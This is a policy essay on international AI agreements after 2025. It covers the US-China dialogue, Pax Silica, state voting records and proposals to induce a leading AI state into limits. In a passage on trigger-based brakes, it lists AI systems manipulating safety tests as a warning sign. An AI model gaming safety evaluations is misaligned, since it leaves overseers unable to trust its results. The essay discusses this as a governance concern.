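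On 19 November Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia issued a short joint declaration in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. The declaration covers reform of the UN, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but it doesn't mention AI. Since the AI dialogue involves only two of the three leaders, its absence from the declaration doesn't show that it failed.

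Neither the United States nor China appears to have published results from the November exchange by early December. A Brookings event on 23 November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), was still about how the two governments were advancing the dialogue and the channel.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Six months later, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, though the agreement included no way to verify compliance. This is the clearest limit on AI that the two countries have accepted together. It was probably easy to accept, since neither president is likely to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

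### A pact without China

On 15 November, three days before the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies met in Shenzhen, the United States and some of its partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protect the technologies and infrastructure on which advanced AI depends. Early reports listed nine governments. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story, names the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The US State Department's release adds Singapore, for a total of ten, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

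The signatories agreed on a common way of identifying sensitive technologies, such as those whose theft could give a hostile state a military advantage, and critical infrastructure, such as ports and energy networks. They also promised to enforce their own protective rules more strictly and proposed five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks". None of the groups is meant to limit what the signatories themselves develop. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that the text doesn't name China, although it covers economic coercion and unauthorised transfers of technology. The text also leaves open how the signatories will carry out their promises.

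The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative that began in December 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes its aim as building a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China over AI supply chains. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that by mid-2026 it had 24 member countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan. Critics object that it is unfocused and not binding.

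In June, 35 economies signed a related statement on the opportunities of AI. At its launch, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said governments shouldn't approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction" (IANS, *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership*, 2026). According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026), by August the State Department had prepared a letter telling those 35 they would have to choose between the American coalition and a rival Chinese framework.

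The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily called the pact an "exclusive small circle" and accused its signatories of blockading the AI supply chain (*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, 2026).

Pax Silica resembles the clubs in climate economics in some ways, since members hope for benefits that outsiders don't get. But Nordhaus's climate club penalizes outsiders to make them join, whereas Pax Silica is meant to protect its members from China, the most important outsider. It doesn't offer to ease the pressure on China in return for accepting safety rules. The signatories restrict the flow of technology to others but not their own AI development.

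Pressing other states to choose sides would count as blocking if it kept them out of an agreement that limited AI. There is no good evidence that the Chinese framework would limit AI. The pressure could still make a broad safety agreement harder to reach later, because states that depend on American chips may hesitate to sign anything Washington dislikes. Chatham House argues that anxiety about access to advanced AI has already made middle powers less interested in strict rules.

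### How often the two leading states refused

The table shows how the United States and China responded to ten of the texts. It leaves out the G7 statements and the San Francisco Declaration, which China had no chance to sign, and the votes on autonomous weapons.

| Text | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call on military AI | February 2023 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Bletchley declaration | November 2023 | Accepted | Accepted |
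| UN resolution on AI | March 2024 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Seoul ministers' statement | May 2024 | Accepted | Declined |
| Council of Europe treaty | September 2024 | Signed | Not involved |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI | September 2024 | Accepted | Declined |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | Declined | Accepted |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI | February 2026 | Declined | Declined |
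| Members of the UN scientific panel | February 2026 | Voted against | Voted in favour |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Accepted | Accepted |

The United States, which was ahead in AI, turned down three of ten texts, and China turned down three of nine, so being ahead made no visible difference. The size of the lead made no visible difference either, since the United States accepted every text in 2023 and 2024, when its best models were further ahead of China's than in 2026.

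The United States changed presidents in January 2025. It accepted all six texts under Biden and one of four under Trump. Two administrations made all ten decisions, so the decisions are not ten separate pieces of evidence. A single change of attitude at the top could account for the whole pattern.

Expected gain may still explain that change. Trump may value winning more than Biden did, or worry less about disaster. But Biden also cared about the race, since he tightened the controls on chip exports to China. The two presidents may have disagreed less about whether America would win than about whether signing a vague declaration could hurt its chances.

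### Other reasons for refusing

Kraus offers several explanations for the American change that have little to do with winning. Some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing policies on issues such as misinformation and diversity. The Trump administration also resents European rules that have led to large fines for American technology companies. And Trump distrusts multilateral agreements in general. In his first term he withdrew, or moved to withdraw, from the Paris climate agreement, the World Health Organization and the nuclear deal with Iran, among others. An observer could have predicted the American refusal at the Paris AI summit from this record alone.

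The San Francisco Declaration complicates that account. The administration is willing to sign international texts on AI when it has shaped them and chosen the other signatories. The same goes for its dialogue with China. It seems to dislike forums where many other states can set the terms. This would explain why it opposed a UN panel that had no power to limit anyone, which an expected winner had little reason to fear. An expected winner might still worry that a weak institution would grow stronger, but the administration objected to the UN's role as such.

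Dislike of the wording explains some refusals better than expected gains from AI do. Britain signed at Bletchley, Seoul, A Coruña and New Delhi and refused only in Paris, though its stake in the AI race was much the same throughout. Some observers suspected it was following Washington, which British officials denied. If the observers were right, Britain refused because of what it hoped to gain from the United States rather than from AI.

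Industry lobbying is harder to separate from expected gain, because governments often judge the national interest partly by what their companies want. France is the clearest case. It proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. Between those two moves, the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, warned that the law could kill the company. Kraus cites the episode as evidence that the retreat from safety began before Trump's return.

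France fits the idea of an expected winner fairly well. It supported strict rules while it had little to lose from them, and resisted them once it had a promising AI developer of its own. Yet it signed every summit declaration, so judged by signatures alone it would look like one of the most cooperative states.

By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had begun asking for a slower pace of AI development, and Trump resisted. Lobbying against limits can't fully explain why a government refuses limits that its leading companies have called for. However, other companies may have opposed a slowdown, and ABC News reported that Trump had consulted Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

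Chatham House puts more weight on expected gain. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models. The claim about the United States goes too far, because a domestic law can't slow down Chinese developers, so an American government that feared an uncontrolled race would have something to gain from a treaty. The claim about China is plausible but untested, because the texts that China has considered so far didn't require inspections.

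Expected gain doesn't explain how several states voted. Paraguay voted against the UN panel. Mali, Russia, Belarus and India were the only states to vote against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023. Paraguay and Mali are unlikely to build the systems in question, and their ties to more powerful states are a more likely reason for their votes. India's vote is also ambiguous, because India preferred to keep the subject within the weapons convention.

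### Weak texts and costly limits

Between 2023 and 2026, many states signed AI declarations that required very little of them. Their signatures are poor evidence of how they would respond to an agreement that required major sacrifices. A state that signed a weak declaration might also accept a strict treaty, or it might have signed because the declaration was weak. Refusals are also hard to interpret, since a state may have objected to the forum, the wording or the people who wrote the declaration.

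Governments have considered binding rules on AI in three cases, and each time a state with something at stake tried to weaken or stop them. The United States tried to exempt private companies from the Council of Europe treaty. According to Chatham House, France and Germany succeeded in softening the AI Act's requirements. The United States, Russia and India resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons. US opposition crosses party lines, since the Biden administration took part in two of these three efforts.

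The AI Act is especially informative because EU laws can pass by a qualified majority and bind every member. France couldn't protect Mistral by staying out, so it tried to weaken the text. A state that can refuse to join a treaty has less need to argue over its contents, and its objections may never appear in a draft.

Three cases are very few, and they are easy to pick out after the fact. They also concern human rights, products and weapons rather than a limit on building frontier models. No government appears to have formally proposed such a limit to the others. Diplomats may have held back because they expected the leading states to refuse, and that would be the most successful kind of blocking. But they may have thought that nobody could verify a limit, or that the danger was too uncertain. Lists of signatories don't show which of these reasons applied.

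The best evidence that expected gain matters comes from the Washington summit. The Trump administration had chosen the forum and the partner, so distrust of the UN can't explain its reluctance there. Two leading American developers had already said they were slowing down. Trump still didn't want new guardrails, citing American leadership. But no public account of the summit suggests Xi offered to accept limits either. China might have refused a binding cap if Trump had asked for one.

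## What could bring an expected winner into an AI agreement

No government appears to have offered a leading state anything in return for accepting a limit on frontier AI. Most ideas for such offers come from researchers, and many would appeal more to states that are behind than to one that expects to win.

### Letting the leader keep its lead

The simplest offer is an agreement under which the leader stays ahead. Followers give up the chance to overtake it in exchange for a safer world. The leader has little reason to refuse, since it keeps its chance of winning and faces less danger.

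Negotiators could set unequal limits that preserve the leading state's advantage. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did this for battleships, allowing Japan three tons for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. An AI agreement could likewise give the leader a higher cap on computing power. Amodei's proposal to combine a slowdown with export controls would have a similar effect without setting a ratio.

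The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) describes cooperation that would require even less of the leading state. It argues that the United States has a national security interest in working with China on AI safety, and that this does not require trust, shared frontier models or a slower American programme. An expected winner could agree to such work now, but the work would reduce the danger only if it produced better safety methods and developers used them.

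States that are behind are the most likely to reject unequal terms. Japan, for example, gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, which allowed it less battleship tonnage than Britain or the United States. Negotiators would also find it harder to fix a ratio for AI, because a seven-month lead can't be measured the way a battleship's tonnage can.

A follower also has to worry about what the leader will do with its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. The United States could make breaking the promise damaging to itself, for instance by staking its reputation on a public pledge, or try to make itself unable to carry out such an attack.

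Neither is easy, because a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that has gained overwhelming power, and a later president may want different things from the one who made the promise. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible if rivals doubt that AI can bring such dominance, or expect any dominance to be temporary. They write about preventing war, but a follower would need much the same reassurance before signing a treaty that kept it behind.

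### What followers could pay

Followers could instead ask for equal terms and compensate the leader for accepting them. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a follower could make up for a strong leader's small loss and still be far better off than in a race. The follower might offer mineral supplies, access to its markets or a concession in a dispute unrelated to AI, none of which would help the leader build more dangerous systems.

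The compensation a leader needs rises quickly with the value it places on winning. Suppose that an equal agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning is worth 3 instead of Aarne and Petrie's 1.5, and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A leader with an 80% chance of winning then expects 2.16 from a race, so it needs 1.16 in compensation to accept an equal agreement. The follower expects 0.54 from a race, so it can give up at most 0.46. At this level of risk, the two can reach a deal only if winning is worth no more than about 2.2 times as much as an equal agreement. A leader that hopes for lasting military supremacy probably values winning more than that.

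### Sharing the benefits of AI

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things states could share: the resources for building AI, such as computing power and data; access to finished systems; and the money AI earns. States could share any of these on the condition that recipients follow safety rules.

Under benefit sharing, the states that host the most advanced developers would share their gains from AI with others. In January 2025, those states were mainly the United States and China. An expected winner would therefore be the one sharing, so benefit sharing alone gives it little reason to accept limits. Benefit sharing is better understood as something a leader can offer other states in exchange for their restraint.

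Dennis and colleagues identify some benefits for a state that shares AI. Its companies could win customers in growing markets, and the countries it helps might enforce its export controls or support its preferred rules. These benefits give a leading state reasons to share AI, but it could get most of them without limiting its own development.

People in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so a promise of access may also be worth little to followers unless the leader is prepared to withdraw that access. Sharing chips or training methods would be worth more, but could spread dangerous capabilities. Cash avoids that problem, although voters in the country giving it may object.

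Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose a much larger exchange in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). A single international organisation would develop the most advanced AI, and its members would accept a moratorium on such development everywhere else. They argue that states would have strong incentives to join, even without access to the consortium's internal research, because they would share in the economic benefits and greater safety. That is plausible for a country with no frontier developer, but a leader would have to give up its own programme for a share in a joint one.

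### Trading knowledge for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a narrower bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops its own research. They compare it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which offers states civilian nuclear help in exchange for not acquiring nuclear weapons.

In the model, two states accumulate knowledge about AI. Any new discovery may produce transformative AI, after which the winner gains and the loser suffers in every later period. Research also causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the bargain, the leader gives the other state one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, they race.

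Under the agreement that Stafford and Trager model, the laggard stops competing and gets useful technology from the leader without paying for research. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Accidents halve on average, because only one state is doing research and it has already tested whatever it shares. The model leaves out spending on safety, but they expect the leader would feel less pressure to cut corners on safety once the laggard stopped competing.

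Whether the leader and the laggard agree can depend on the size of the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. With a gap of three or more, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries. Each is worth 0.9 per period to the leader if kept and 0.45 if shared, and a distant laggard isn't dangerous enough to justify giving up the difference. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the leader refuses at every gap. A higher penalty can therefore help bring about an agreement, because it makes the leader more eager to remove a rival.

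A leader can sometimes persuade a laggard to stop research by sharing knowledge when cash would fail. If the leader offers cash, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the laggard stays close enough to resume the race. This advantage matters most when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. In other cases, only cash works.

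The leader and the laggard can also reach a deal despite some secrecy, for some values of the costs and risks. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, and in another it can't see what the leader has discovered.

However, the bargain has a serious weakness as a way of persuading an expected winner, because it lets the leader keep building the most advanced systems, and the leader could still lose control of them. A very confident leader may refuse even this bargain. The comparison with the NPT is also limited, since the five nuclear powers already had their weapons when they joined the treaty.

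### Chips, markets and certificates

Other proposals would penalize states that refuse to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes institutions that rely on control over computing power. One would give states access to the best chips only if they accepted oversight of large training runs. Another, an American-led partnership among allies, would develop frontier AI. The partnership might make the package attractive to the United States, but it would give China a reason to reject the package.

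In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues propose broader use of trade restrictions. An international body would certify countries whose AI rules met a common standard. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries what they needed to build AI.

Chip restrictions put pressure mainly on followers, because American companies design most of the best chips. A threat to close markets could also put pressure on the leader, but only if enough importers acted together. Suppose a leader gains 20 by refusing an agreement, and its companies earn 50 abroad. If half of that market closes, the leader loses 25 and signs. If only a third closes, the leader loses about 17 and stays out. The importers would then have given up the best AI without getting an agreement, so each has reason to wait for the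 others.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Countries that didn't join would face export controls on chips and, if necessary, sanctions.

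Scher and colleagues expect these measures, together with offers of security and access to AI, to bring in nearly every other state once the United States and China have agreed. But the draft contains little to persuade those two. Each would have a veto on an executive council. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run of more than 10²² operations, so either country could stop the other's larger projects. Developers would also have to show all their training code and data for such runs to an international technical body.

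The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require an American government that expects to win to give a rival power over its AI programme. They acknowledge that the United States would cede its lead, but argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable and that leaders who understood the danger would agree. The treaty therefore depends on leaders first changing their minds about the risk, and its penalties apply only after they have done so.

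They also describe how governments might work up to an agreement in stages. The United States and China could begin with joint declarations and research on verification, then open secure channels and notify each other of large training runs. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps. Starting small lets a reluctant state test its partner at little risk, although it may also let that state stop after the easy steps.

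### Agreeing now to brake later

An expected winner may accept a limit that applies only if AI proves dangerous. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that governments agree on warning signs rather than on a pace of AI development. The signs might include AI doing much more AI research by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or a sharp improvement in biological or cyber capabilities. If these signs appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would have to slow or pause specified work.

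An agreement to brake only if warning signs appear can make use of states' disagreement about risk. Suppose braking would reduce the leader's gains by 20 units, and the leader thinks there is a 10% chance that the signs will appear. Signing would then reduce its expected gains by only 2, compared with 20 for an immediate cap. A worried state that would gain 30 from the brake, and puts the chance at 60%, values the agreement at 18. The two can agree because the leader thinks it will probably never have to brake.

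A leader would be more willing to sign if signs of a dangerous capability at one developer triggered the brake for every developer. The leader will probably reach such a capability first, so if the brake applied only to the developer that showed the signs, the follower could catch up while the leader waited.

Safety tests may be the weakest part of an AI agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes giving a network of national AI safety institutes the authority to pause development when risks are unacceptable. But it also reports that small changes to the wording of a test can change a model's score considerably, and that Britain's institute does not claim its tests can certify a system as safe. A government close to winning the AI race would have strong reason to dispute an unfavorable result.

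One suggested remedy is to agree beforehand on tests that would convince a sceptic. For example, a controlled trial could measure whether untrained people could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would be slow and would need to be run safely, but its result would be harder to dismiss than a benchmark score.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think that governments may agree only after a crisis. They want diplomats to prepare treaties with agreed red lines in advance, and safety institutes to have the legal power to act in an emergency. They point to the nuclear safety rules that followed the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 and the bank regulations that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08.

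A crisis could change an expected winner's estimate of the danger, which few other inducements can do. But it might come too late or look like a rival's attack. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning that a shared emergency doesn't guarantee cooperation. After an accident in another country, a leader might also conclude that their own country's developers were more careful.

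### Rules for leaving

A state that isn't sure how dangerous AI will be may be more willing to sign an agreement if it can leave later. Suppose it sees a 30% chance that AI will prove uncontrollable. In that case, an agreement is worth 100 to the state and a race is worth 20. If AI proves controllable, the agreement is worth 60 and the race 100. On average, the race is worth 76 and a permanent agreement 72, so the state refuses to sign. If it could instead leave after learning that AI was controllable, and leaving then was worth 90, the agreement would be worth 93 on average and the state would sign.

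Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap on computing power. If the signatories couldn't accept its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A signatory could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests.

Finke bases the notice period for withdrawal on how quickly an outsider could build a data centre once it had enough chips for a training run at the limit. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so signatories would need to be free to respond within that time. If no outsider could reach the frontier, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

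Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. Before leaving, a state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its most important chipmaking equipment. These conditions would protect the other members from a sudden race. But in the example above, they would also remove most of what the state hoped to gain by leaving, and therefore its reason to sign.

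Easy exit is also risky, because a rival can leave just as easily. Developers that expect a five-year agreement to lapse may also spend those years preparing to race. No exit rule will satisfy a leading state that fears any delay, but a reasonable compromise might combine a short notice period with inspections that continue until the day a state leaves, so that nobody gains a head start.

### If a leader stays out

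States other than the United States and China may have to decide whether to go ahead with an AI agreement that one of the two has not joined. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match either country's AI, but that together middle powers can keep meaningful control over their technology. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help organise them.

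States without leading AI models still control important parts of the supply chain. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and South Korean firms make much of the memory. Other states have large markets or data centres. If all these states denied a leader access to what they control, they could slow it down considerably.

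Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have the most leverage over American AI of any middle powers, but they are unlikely to use it against the United States. All three depend on American military protection and take part in the American-led Pax Silica.

A pact among middle powers would do little by itself to reduce the danger. If the United States and China each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the middle powers together had a 1% chance, the total risk would be about 19.8%. Removing the middle powers' share would lower it to 19%.

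The pact could still make a later agreement between the leading states easier. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China paused together without binding anyone else, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A leading state can cite this danger as a reason to refuse. That reason would be weaker if other states had already promised not to build frontier systems and had opened their data centres to inspection. Those states would also give up little by doing so while they were still far behind.

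Pressure is riskier. Suppose a state expects to gain 60 more from a race than from an agreement over ten years, and loses 10 a year if other states stop selling it chips. If it can't replace the chips, it loses 100, which is more than it gains by racing, so it has reason to sign. If it can make its own after three years, it loses only 30, so it refuses, and the other states have used up their best means of persuasion. The ban also strengthens the domestic argument for racing.

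Pressure can bring a state into an agreement only if signing would end the pressure. China could reasonably doubt that it would, since the United States hasn't offered to lift its export controls in return for safety rules. Middle powers could take a milder approach by adopting common standards for the AI they buy and inviting the leading AI state to help write them. This would give that state's companies a stake in joining, but it wouldn't stop a developer from training a dangerous model in secret.

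Some writers would go further and threaten sabotage or force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and that fear of sabotage could deter such attempts. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow cyberattacks and strikes on data centres as a last resort, against both members and outsiders. The main objection is that an attack on a nuclear-armed state could start a far larger war. Members may promise each other not to treat such a strike as aggression, but that promise would not bind outsiders. The attacker might also have misjudged how close its target was to superintelligence.

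### Which offer suits which kind of gain

A state that is ahead in AI and hopes for a strategic advantage has the least to gain from money or trade. It would probably be most willing to accept terms that preserved most of its lead, or a pause that applied to every state once agreed warning signs appeared. Such a pause suits a leading state that thinks the danger is small, because it doesn't expect the signs to appear. If that state also believes that even a short pause could make it lose its chance at permanent supremacy, neither offer is likely to be enough until it becomes more worried about losing control of AI.

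A state that profits from exports is easier to satisfy than a leader seeking supremacy. Other countries could guarantee access to their markets for certified products, and a fund for sharing AI's benefits could buy some of the exporter's services for poorer countries. The fund would bring the exporter customers, though it would be a burden to a leader seeking supremacy. Certification would work less well on a country whose companies release free open models, as China's do, because users can copy those models without importing them through customs. Such a state might want an exemption for models below an agreed level of capability.

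A state that expects to gain from its rivals' disruption may refuse an agreement that protects everyone, because the agreement would help its rivals more. Suppose two economies are the same size, and AI would cause one to lose 5% of its output and the other 15%. If the first state cares as much about the gap between their gains as about its own gain, an agreement that prevents both losses is worth 5 − (15 − 5), or −5, to it under Grieco's formula, so it refuses. If the rival pays it 2% of output, the value rises to 7 − (13 − 7), or 1, and it signs. If a third country paid the same amount instead, the value would be −1, because the rival would keep its full benefit.

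A payment from the rival therefore benefits the expected winner twice, because it gains the money and also values the rival's loss of it. The rival is still far better off than it would be without an agreement. But for an economy the size of the United States, 2% of output is around $600 billion a year. Any government would find it hard to pay a competitor that much to give up its hope of seeing the payer suffer, and the competitor would first have to admit that it had this hope.
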